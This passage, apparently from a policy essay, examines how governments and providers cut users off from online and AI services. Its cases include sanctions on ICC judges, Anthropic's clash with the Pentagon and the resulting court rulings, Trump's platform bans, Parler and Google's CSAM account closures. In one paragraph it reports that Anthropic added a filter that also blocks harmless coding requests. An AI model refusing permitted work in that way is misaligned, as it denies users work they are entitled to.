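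Governments had already used sanctions, which prohibit companies from dealing with listed people or organisations, to stop people from using online services. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes, and the US listed its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and that his British bank accounts were blocked. Microsoft said it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court itself, but Khan could still have lost his account.

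By the end of 2025 the US had sanctioned eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, had authorised arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. He told Le Monde that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. He lost ordinary services in Europe, where he lived, because of a decision he made as a judge. No court had convicted him of anything, and the companies did not accuse him of breaking their terms.

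Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about half owned by Russia's Rosneft, similarly lost access to services because of European sanctions. The EU listed Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its email and Teams accounts. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. It sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had applied its own interpretation of EU law to an Indian customer with paid-up licences. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court ruled.

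In this case, an EU decision cut off a company in India through an American provider, which complicates the European complaint about an American kill switch. Nayara also had a better remedy than Guillou. EU law did not clearly require Microsoft to suspend an Indian customer's email, so Nayara could challenge Microsoft's choice in court in India, where Microsoft had a large business to protect. US sanctions plainly forbid American companies to serve the judges, so Guillou would gain little by suing Amazon and would have to persuade the US government to remove him from the sanctions list.

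### How a state can penalise users through a provider

A government can stop someone from using an online service by threatening the provider, without charging her with an offence or even finding out who she is. The provider has the technical means to lock her out, and its terms usually permit it to do so when the law requires. She therefore has little chance of getting compensation from the provider, and may have no practical way to sue the government.

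Providers also tend to cut off more people than the law requires, because they lose little by wrongly excluding a customer. But a company that wilfully breaks US export law risks heavy fines, and its executives risk up to 20 years in prison. When Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, excluding both was the safe choice. Microsoft appears to have made a similar calculation about Nayara, then reconsidered once a lawsuit made the suspension costly too.

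Reddie (2026) argued in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that governments are making AI companies gatekeepers of important technology that must monitor users and judge their intentions under rules neither side fully understands. The Fable 5 settlement took this further. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique but stops more coding requests that are harmless. Customers returned to a more restricted and more closely monitored service, although Congress had passed no law requiring either change.

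Better identity checks would make such orders more precise. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 in June. But the order might then have lasted longer, because much of the pressure to lift it came from American businesses that had also lost access.

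## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

Anthropic was already suing another part of the government over limits on the military's use of Claude when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. The customer had more power than the provider in this dispute, whereas the provider has far more in most disputes over terms of service.

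### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Their terms were looser than Anthropic's ordinary Usage Policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

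Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model running on the Pentagon's systems, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its promise. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction for a new deployment. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. A company that trains a model knows a good deal about how the model fails, so the Pentagon had good reason to take the argument about weapons seriously. On surveillance, Anthropic was mostly judging what the law should forbid,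 a question on which it has no special authority.

On 9 January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second that the military needed it.

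Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later.

### What the designation does

Congress wrote the supply-chain laws mainly to prevent tampering, such as a foreign intelligence agency hiding a weakness in equipment that the military buys. Hegseth used two of them against Anthropic, and Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that they are separate powers. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national security systems, including those that control weapons or handle intelligence. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law, defines the risk more broadly. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in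 Washington, can review a designation under Section 4713.

According to MeriTalk, the label also stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Hegseth claimed a much wider power when he posted that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". That would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write its job advertisements. The government later conceded that he had no authority to issue such a broad order.

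Contractors may still avoid Anthropic more than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider dropping its products entirely. A contractor that keeps Claude for office work may have to show that nobody used it on a missile contract, which it can avoid by buying everyone a different chatbot. Anthropic told the California court that reinstating the government's measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

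### The California ruling

Anthropic challenged both designations and won one of the cases. The two courts disagreed about the government's motive as well as the law.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Judge Rita Lin, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or similar subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
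| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. Her best evidence came from the government's own documents. In the four-page memo justifying the designation, Pentagon official Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and listed this among the reasons a manageable business dispute had become a threat to national security.

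She also found little support for the security concerns. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which they would be unlikely to do if they believed the company was a saboteur.

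Anthropic could claim due process because the government had imposed the penalty, but users banned by Anthropic cannot demand the same from the company. Lin held that Anthropic should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing before the designation took effect. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistake about remote access. The same reasoning supports telling users what they are accused of before closing their accounts.

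Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. But she blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) noted. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals ruling

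Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that appeals court judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains each version of Claude and so influences what it will refuse to do. The company could not alter the version the Pentagon already had, but the Pentagon would eventually need a newer one.

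Katsas worried that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. The fear is reasonable because a refusal in battle could cost lives and no test can cover every situation. But his reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, since developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. In the California case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the definition of supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

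The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view, because he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted the term. But the refusal explains only why the Pentagon would stop using Claude. Lin's account better explains why the housing finance regulator had to stop as well.

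The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower designation. They still partly conflict, because Michael's memo was the main justification for both designations.

The majority also accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could hear from Anthropic afterwards. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The judges concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. The later review was a poor substitute for a hearing beforehand, since Hegseth had already publicly called his decision "final". Users banned by Anthropic face a similar problem when they appeal to Anthropic.

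Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she inferred that it covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract, and Henderson thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Whitford (2026) reported that she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

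Henderson's reading fits a law about tampering better, because a buyer who knows a product's limits can decline to buy it. Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the same hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority answered that contractors also build Claude into what they sell to the Pentagon, and that checking every such use would be slow and expensive. That justifies telling contractors to leave Claude out of military products, but the Pentagon might have been able to do that through its contracts without calling Anthropic a security risk.

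On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

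### "All lawful uses" in other contracts

Hegseth's January order applied to every company selling AI services to the Pentagon. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed a clause that would let agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose.

Anthropic's competitors accepted such terms. In February xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. That agreement also allowed all lawful purposes, but stated that the system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Google reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose" in April,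 with wording that discouraged the same two uses but gave the company no veto over lawful decisions.

OpenAI's limits resemble Anthropic's but leave more to the government. Its weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can change that policy. OpenAI replied that its contract referred to the rules as they stood when it signed, and that it would keep its own safety systems running. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though he was criticising a rival that had just won the Pentagon's business.

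An "all lawful uses" term leaves the remaining limits to Congress, the courts and the executive's own policies, so it protects people only as well as those rules do. For example, federal agencies can buy commercial records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and an AI system could combine them into profiles of millions of people. That might be legal, but many people would still call it mass surveillance.

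### Who should set the limits

One argument for leaving the decision to elected government is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but the public has no vote on who runs Anthropic. A military with several AI suppliers might also have to plan around inconsistent rules. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to a limit only if the Pentagon called them for permission in real time. An officer under attack cannot wait for that permission. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which according to press reports was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

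Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation that Michael complained about. The argument from accountability is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, but weaker against one that states in advance what it will not sell, because the government can then make its decision and buy from somebody else. The "any lawful use" rule also had less democratic backing than the argument implies, since Hegseth, an appointed official, imposed it by memo without a vote in Congress.

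A supplier's right to refuse rests partly on conscience. Most people would think it wrong to force an engineer to build a weapon that she believed would kill the wrong people, and a company is in part a group of such engineers. Another justification is that a supplier that is not allowed to refuse has less reason to tell the buyer where its product is unreliable. A refusal does little harm to a buyer that has alternatives. Hegseth said he had many, and the contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI support this. If only Anthropic's model could do some vital defence task, the company's usage policy would restrict the military almost as a statute does, and its claim to decide alone would be much weaker.

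The same right lets Anthropic turn away the freelance translator. Someone who thinks Anthropic should have to serve her but may refuse the Pentagon needs to explain the difference. One answer is that the Pentagon can negotiate terms, pay a competitor to adapt its model or build its own, while she cannot. Another is that a company could have to accept a customer without having to permit everything the customer wants to do. Anthropic was willing to keep the Pentagon as a customer and objected to only two uses.

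Legislation would address the main weakness on each side. Congress could require human approval before a weapon kills, or forbid agencies from using AI to compile profiles of Americans who are not suspected of anything. Such a law would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary, and independent judges would interpret it. The current statutes contain no such rules, so both courts had to decide whether laws about tampering covered an open disagreement over a contract, and neither could rule on whether autonomous weapons are acceptable.

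Congress may take years to agree on limits, while developers release new models several times a year and many military uses are secret. Until Congress acts, a company's refusal can delay a dangerous use, but only with its own models, and the Pentagon found other suppliers almost immediately.

### Asking the public

AI companies have also experimented with asking ordinary people what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a broadly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults which principles a chatbot should follow. In the exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants could propose principles and vote on other people's through Polis, an online platform that helps identify points of agreement between groups with different opinions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

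The researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and used it to train a small one. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on their list performed about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

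In 2025, OpenAI ran an exercise it called collective alignment, in which more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked alternative answers to contentious questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It found broad agreement and revised some passages where people differed from the Model Spec. It declined to make other changes, including looser rules on political content tailored to individuals, because it feared large-scale manipulation.

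These exercises modestly changed how chatbots answer questions. They did not cover which customers a company should refuse, how it should handle appeals, or whether an army may use its models in autonomous weapons. The samples were large enough to be informative, since a random sample of 1,000 usually measures opinion to within about three percentage points. However, people recruited online are not a truly random sample.

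The bigger weakness is that the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Facebook's votes on its terms could bind the company, but turnout in the last vote was too low to do so. A randomly chosen panel would avoid the turnout problem. A company could give the panel some influence by promising to follow its recommendations unless it published reasons for rejecting them.

### Rules without a public vote

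A usage policy can serve the public even if the public never voted on it. Few people would object to a ban on using AI to produce child abuse material on the grounds that the company hadn't consulted them. Anthropic's two limits also seem intended more for the public's benefit than most of the clauses in its terms that protect its own business. The limits protect people who are not its customers, and Anthropic risked billions of dollars by keeping them. It may have hoped that a reputation for principle would attract customers and staff, but a company interested only in revenue would probably have signed.

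However, a company can drop even a good rule. Anthropic published and explained its two limits, so people could at least judge its reasons. But it had already given up most of its other restrictions on military use during the negotiations, and no outsider could have stopped it from giving up these two as well. An American whose movements the Pentagon might track has no contract with Anthropic to enforce.

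In theory, the Pentagon's approach might protect someone under surveillance better than the company's promise, because a court can stop unlawful surveillance, but that person would first have to discover the surveillance. A statute with independent inspectors who can see classified uses would offer better protection than either the company's promise or a general reference to the law.

A public vote might not protect her either, because a frightened majority could approve surveillance of an unpopular minority. Constitutional rights exist partly to prevent that.

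## Earlier bans by social media, cloud and email providers

In February 2026, President Trump accused Anthropic of putting its terms of service above the Constitution. Five years earlier, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had suspended his accounts under their terms after his supporters stormed the US Capitol. His case and two others from early 2021 show how much recourse a banned user had through a private review board, a court and a company's appeals process.

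### Trump's indefinite suspension

On 6 January 2021, with rioters still inside the Capitol, Trump posted a video on Facebook and Instagram telling them to go home and adding, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video and a second post, and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely, and two weeks later it asked its Oversight Board to review the decision. Facebook, now called Meta, had created the Board as an independent check on its moderation. The company must follow the Board's rulings on individual cases but can reject its policy recommendations.

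The Oversight Board's *Former President Trump's suspension*, published on 5 May 2021, upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. Facebook prohibited praise for people engaged in violence, and Trump had praised the rioters while the riot was under way. The Board also applied a test from international human rights law, which requires a restriction on speech to rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to the risk of harm. The Board considered a suspension proportionate because Trump was president, had at least 35 million followers on Facebook alone, and was posting while people were in danger.

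The indefinite length of Trump's suspension failed the test because no published rule provided for it. Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently. Facebook had no criteria for deciding when, or whether, Trump could return. The Board gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty consistent with its rules. Facebook could still have banned him permanently if it had justified the ban.

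The Board recommended that Facebook suspend influential users for fixed periods, check before each suspension ended whether the danger had passed, and suspend them again if it had not. In June 2021 Facebook set Trump's suspension at two years. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump banned from Facebook's networks for at least two years* reported that political leaders who broke the rules during unrest could now face restrictions of one month to two years, depending on the violation, their history and the potential harm. In January 2023 Meta reinstated Trump, with stricter penalties for violations than other users faced. It dropped the stricter penalties in July 2024 to treat the presidential candidates equally, according to Axios' *Meta removes Trump account restrictions ahead of 2024 election* (2024).

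Just Security's *Is Meta Up for the Challenge Now That It's Reinstated Trump* argued that Meta still had "just as much discretion as ever". A range of one month to two years does give Meta wide latitude. But Trump at least got a date for a review, and the banned Claude users who complained in October 2026 did not describe getting one.

The Board also lacked a court's power to demand evidence. It asked Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. One subject Facebook avoided was whether politicians had contacted it about the suspension.

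### The lawsuits and settlements

Trump sued all three companies in July 2021. A federal judge dismissed the Twitter case in May 2022, as Goldman recounted in *Twitter Defeats Trump's Deplatforming Lawsuit*. The judge found that Twitter was a private company and that critical remarks by a few members of Congress did not make its decision a government action. Twitter's terms also let it act against any account "for any or no reason", so its motives were irrelevant to Trump's claim of deceptive practices.

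All three companies nevertheless settled after Trump won back the presidency. Meta agreed in January 2025 to pay $25 million, according to MPR News' *Meta agrees to pay Trump $25 million to settle lawsuit* (2025). X, formerly Twitter, paid around $10 million in February, according to CTV News' *YouTube to pay US$24.5 million to settle Trump lawsuit*. YouTube agreed in September to pay $24.5 million. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay $24.5 Million to End Trump Jan. 6 Ban Lawsuit* (2025) reported that $22 million would go toward a new White House ballroom and the rest to other plaintiffs.

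These payments created no legal right to an account. A settlement binds only the people who sign it, and YouTube's expressly admitted no liability, according to Good Morning America's *YouTube agrees to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump lawsuit*. Trump had regained all three accounts by 2023, before any company paid him. Courts had dismissed similar suits, so the companies probably paid to avoid a fight with a sitting president, not because they expected to lose. An ordinary user lacks that leverage and would need legislation, such as the Texas and Florida laws against viewpoint-based bans that reached the Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

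### The Board's first permanent ban

Meta's Oversight Board first ruled on a permanent ban in June 2026, in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*. Meta had closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after its owner posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta closes accounts in general.

The Board said users should have clear rules before a ban and detailed reasons after it, including whether software was involved or a government had asked for the ban. Users should be able to explain themselves in writing when they appeal, and companies should give priority to human review of borderline cases. The Board also objected that, for very serious violations, Meta had no penalty between its ordinary strikes and a permanent ban, and said a long but temporary suspension might sometimes be fairer. Meta had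 restricted this account ten times, but each restriction only stopped the owner from broadcasting live.

More than 750 people sent usable comments. Many said Meta had banned them for child exploitation material they had never posted, and some said a hacker had used their account. Others said they could not appeal or download their files, or described harm to their finances, social lives and mental health. People with a grievance chose to write in, so the comments cannot show how often Meta makes mistakes.

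Meta itself referred the case to the Board as a pilot, so the ruling did not give other banned users a way to appeal. The Board received no statement from the man who lost the account. Meta found the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

### Parler and Amazon Web Services

Parler was a social network that marketed itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and removed as little content as possible. It ran on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 9 January 2021, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend all services just before midnight on 10 January because Parler could not control posts encouraging violence. Parler, which said it had 15 million user accounts, went offline that night.

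In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), Parler asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington to order AWS to restore the service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January. Parler made no free speech claim and relied mainly on competition law and its contract with AWS.

Section 7.2(b)(i) of Parler's contract with AWS let either side terminate for a material breach the other had not fixed within 30 days of notice. Parler said it never got those 30 days. But the next clause let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had a right to suspend, and section 6 let it suspend once it determined that Parler was in breach. Section 4.2 made Parler responsible for its users' posts, and AWS prohibited content that was abusive or "otherwise objectionable".

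Parler did not deny that it had broken these rules, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. The 30-day period gave it no protection because AWS could use the faster clause instead. Parler could hardly have found a better contract elsewhere. Goldman, in *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, observed that every hosting agreement reserves a right to suspend or terminate customers who break the provider's usage policy.

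The competition claim failed for lack of evidence. Parler accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter and tolerating similar posts there, but AWS did not yet host Twitter's feed. Parler said it faced "extinction". Rothstein accepted that such harm might be irreparable, but noted Parler's admission that money could compensate for much of it. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent posts two weeks after the riot.

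Her ruling was preliminary and did not dismiss Parler's claims, but she did not think the question was close. An early order is often the most valuable remedy for a business that is offline. Parler's users fared worse, because even those who had posted nothing violent lost the service, and they had no contract with AWS.

### The father who lost his Google account

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and took photographs to track the problem. His wife called their health care provider, and a nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to review before a video appointment. The father's phone automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Two days later Google disabled his account. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor*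 (2022) identified him only as Mark.

Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, including his record of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because his phone plan was with Google. Other companies sent their security codes to that number or to his Gmail address, so he could not log in to many of his accounts with them. The police officer who investigated Mark concluded that no crime had occurred but, because of the ban, could not reach him by phone or email. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December.

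He appealed again and enclosed the police report, but Google rejected the appeal. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures and had found an earlier video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought this was probably a family moment he had filmed one morning, but he could not check because Google had locked him out of the file.

Google treated a father in Houston almost identically the next day. He was a paying customer in the middle of buying a house. Police cleared him too, but he did not get his account back either.

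US law required Google to report suspected abuse material, and the reporter who saw Mark's photographs thought it was understandable that Google had flagged them. But Google chose to keep his account closed after the police had cleared him. Google could argue that its rules are stricter than criminal law. It told the Houston father that he had broken its terms by sending the pictures to his wife through its chat service.

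A lawsuit would probably not have helped them. In *Baker v. Google* (2024), a woman who denied uploading child sexual abuse material sued without a lawyer after Google rejected her appeal. The court dismissed her claims because she identified nothing in the contract that stopped Google from removing her account, and because Google is not the state (Goldman, 2024, *Google Can Terminate Account Based on CSAM Allegations*).

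### What Google changed

In October 2022 Google promised more detailed reasons for suspensions and an appeals process that would accept documents from the police and independent professionals. *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022) also disclosed about 270,000 account suspensions in the first half of that year. Jasper, a Google executive, called the false positive rate "incredibly low" but gave no figure. If 1% of those suspensions were mistakes, Google would have wrongly shut out about 2,700 people in six months.

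Two checks at other companies are less reassuring. According to the digital rights group EFF, a Facebook study of 150 accounts reported to the authorities found that 75% had shared the images without malice, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. Even when software identifies an image correctly, then, a company can be misled about the person who sent it. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities over files that matched known images, but manual review confirmed only 31 of them.

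Google began giving clearer reasons for bans, but some users still could not recover their accounts by appealing. In 2023, a seven-year-old in Australia uploaded a video of his bottom to YouTube, and Google told his mother, Jennifer Watkins, that it had banned her for child exploitation. According to NZ Herald, she lost her email, photographs and work schedule, and Google rejected her repeated appeals for more than a month. It restored the account a day after a reporter asked about it. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (Tsai, 2023) describes a mother in Colorado who also got her account back through a reporter, after waiting four months.

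Google now says it may warn the user, restrict particular products or disable the whole account, depending on how serious the violation is. It reviews at most two appeals, and the user can add information to the second. This improves on the all-or-nothing penalty that Mark received, but it does not reliably prevent mistaken bans from lasting a long time. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* described an app developer who lost his accounts for months after uploading a widely used AI training dataset. He had not known that it contained abuse images, and he reported it to a child safety organisation.

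### What happens to people after a ban

Researchers have mostly studied whether deplatforming reduces the influence of the people removed. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) examined 165 bans affecting 101 influencers. It compared the change in attention after a ban with the change over the same period for influencers not yet banned, measuring attention across the internet instead of on one site. Attention to the banned influencers fell overall, so they did not simply take their audience elsewhere.

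The effects on ordinary users are more mixed. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2024) analysed 16 million comments by about 17,000 Reddit users from before and after the site closed nearly 2,000 communities. Of the affected users, 15.6% left Reddit. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but 5% of users became over 70% more toxic. Reddit had closed their communities but not their accounts, so they could keep using the site, unlike users who are banned.

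People who move to less regulated sites may become more extreme. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) cites studies in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit were more toxic on Gab, a site with looser rules. After Reddit banned a large pro-Trump forum, members who moved to their own website posted less but more aggressively. Such studies can miss people who stopped posting. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023), for example, tracked 454 users suspended from Twitter, all of whom had verified accounts on a rival site, Gettr.

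None of this research measured lost income, files or friendships. The comments to the Oversight Board are more relevant to these losses but are not a reliable measure of them.

### What carries over to AI accounts

Trump lost an audience when platforms banned him, whereas someone banned from a chatbot mainly loses a tool for private work. A politician cannot move millions of followers to another site unless each of them decides to join it. The freelance translator has no followers on Claude, so she could do much of her work with a competing chatbot the same day if its provider accepts her, though her saved conversations and working setup would be harder to replace. The research on attention and toxicity is therefore of little use for judging how a ban would harm her.

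Privacy also makes a mistaken ban harder to expose. Anyone could read Trump's posts and judge whether they broke Facebook's rules, and 9,666 people sent the Board their views. Usually only the translator and her provider can see the conversation that led to her ban, so she needs specific reasons and an independent reviewer more than he did.

AI providers often have gentler options. Facebook suspended Trump partly because his next post could have reached millions of people before anyone reviewed it. A chatbot's answer initially reaches one person, and the provider can refuse a dangerous request while leaving the account open. The provider may still need to ban someone who keeps seeking help with an attack. For lesser breaches, it could follow the Board's advice and suspend the account for a fixed period.

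The Parler ruling matters most to companies that build products on someone else's model, since they too can lose access because of what some of their customers do. A company that can switch to a second model is better protected than Parler was, but it has to arrange this before it is banned.

Mark's case is the closest to an ordinary chatbot user's situation, because it involved private files and an innocent purpose that software could not recognise. A worried parent might now send the same kind of photograph to a chatbot, especially since OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for health questions. Anthropic, like Google, uses software to look for abuse images that are not on any list of known images.

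What else the parent would lose depends on which company runs the chatbot. Anthropic does not provide her email or phone service, but Google offers its Gemini chatbot through the same account as Gmail. Android Authority reported an anonymous claim that a teenager's whole family lost their Google accounts because he misused Gemini. Google pointed to possible holes in the story, so the claim is weak evidence. Dave Willner, a Stanford fellow who has worked on safety at several technology companies, called Watkins's experience "a good argument for spreading out your digital life". A user who does this can lose her chatbot and still keep the email address she needs to contact her clients.

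## The AI neutrality proposal and the law of common carriers

Amazon could remove Parler from its servers because their contract allowed it. In some industries, the law overrides such contracts. Railways and telephone companies are common carriers, which must serve anyone who pays and follows reasonable rules. In January 2026, a policy group at Vanderbilt University proposed a weaker version of this duty for companies that sell access to AI models.

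### Where the duty to serve came from

English courts have required innkeepers to accept travellers since at least the fourteenth century. In the seventeenth century the judge Matthew Hale described similar duties for operators of public ferries, who had to run on time, keep their boats in order and charge a reasonable toll. He also thought the owner of the only wharf in a port could not charge whatever he liked, because such property was "affected with a public interest".

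The Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) brought Hale's phrase into American constitutional law. Illinois had capped the price of storing grain in Chicago, where 14 warehouses handled much of the grain going from the western states to the east coast. The warehouse owners agreed prices among themselves. One firm argued that the cap deprived it of property without due process, but the Court upheld the cap seven to two. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that an owner who devotes property to a public use "must submit to be controlled by the public for the common good" until they give up the business.

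No single company owned the Chicago warehouses, so a legislature could cite *Munn* to support regulating a handful of AI providers. But the ruling only allowed Illinois to regulate, so a banned user could not rely on it to sue Anthropic and would need a statute. Later decisions narrowed *Munn*, until *Nebbia v. New York* (1934) let states control prices in almost any industry for a reasonable purpose.

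In an opinion published with the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2021) of 5 April, Justice Clarence Thomas reviewed the tests for which businesses have a duty to serve. Under one test, a business has the duty if it presents itself as open to everyone, as an English court said of carriers in 1850. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably meet that test, since anyone in a supported country can sign up. Some scholars would impose the duty only on a company with substantial market power, which is much harder to show for AI. In 1914 the Court suggested a third test, whether a business has become a matter of public concern. Thomas thought this "hardly helpful", because most things can be described that way.

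He found the clearest precedents in transport and communications. In 1894 the Court said telegraph companies had to serve all customers alike. An AI model is only loosely like a telegraph, because a telegraph company delivers the customer's own message, while a chatbot writes a new one.

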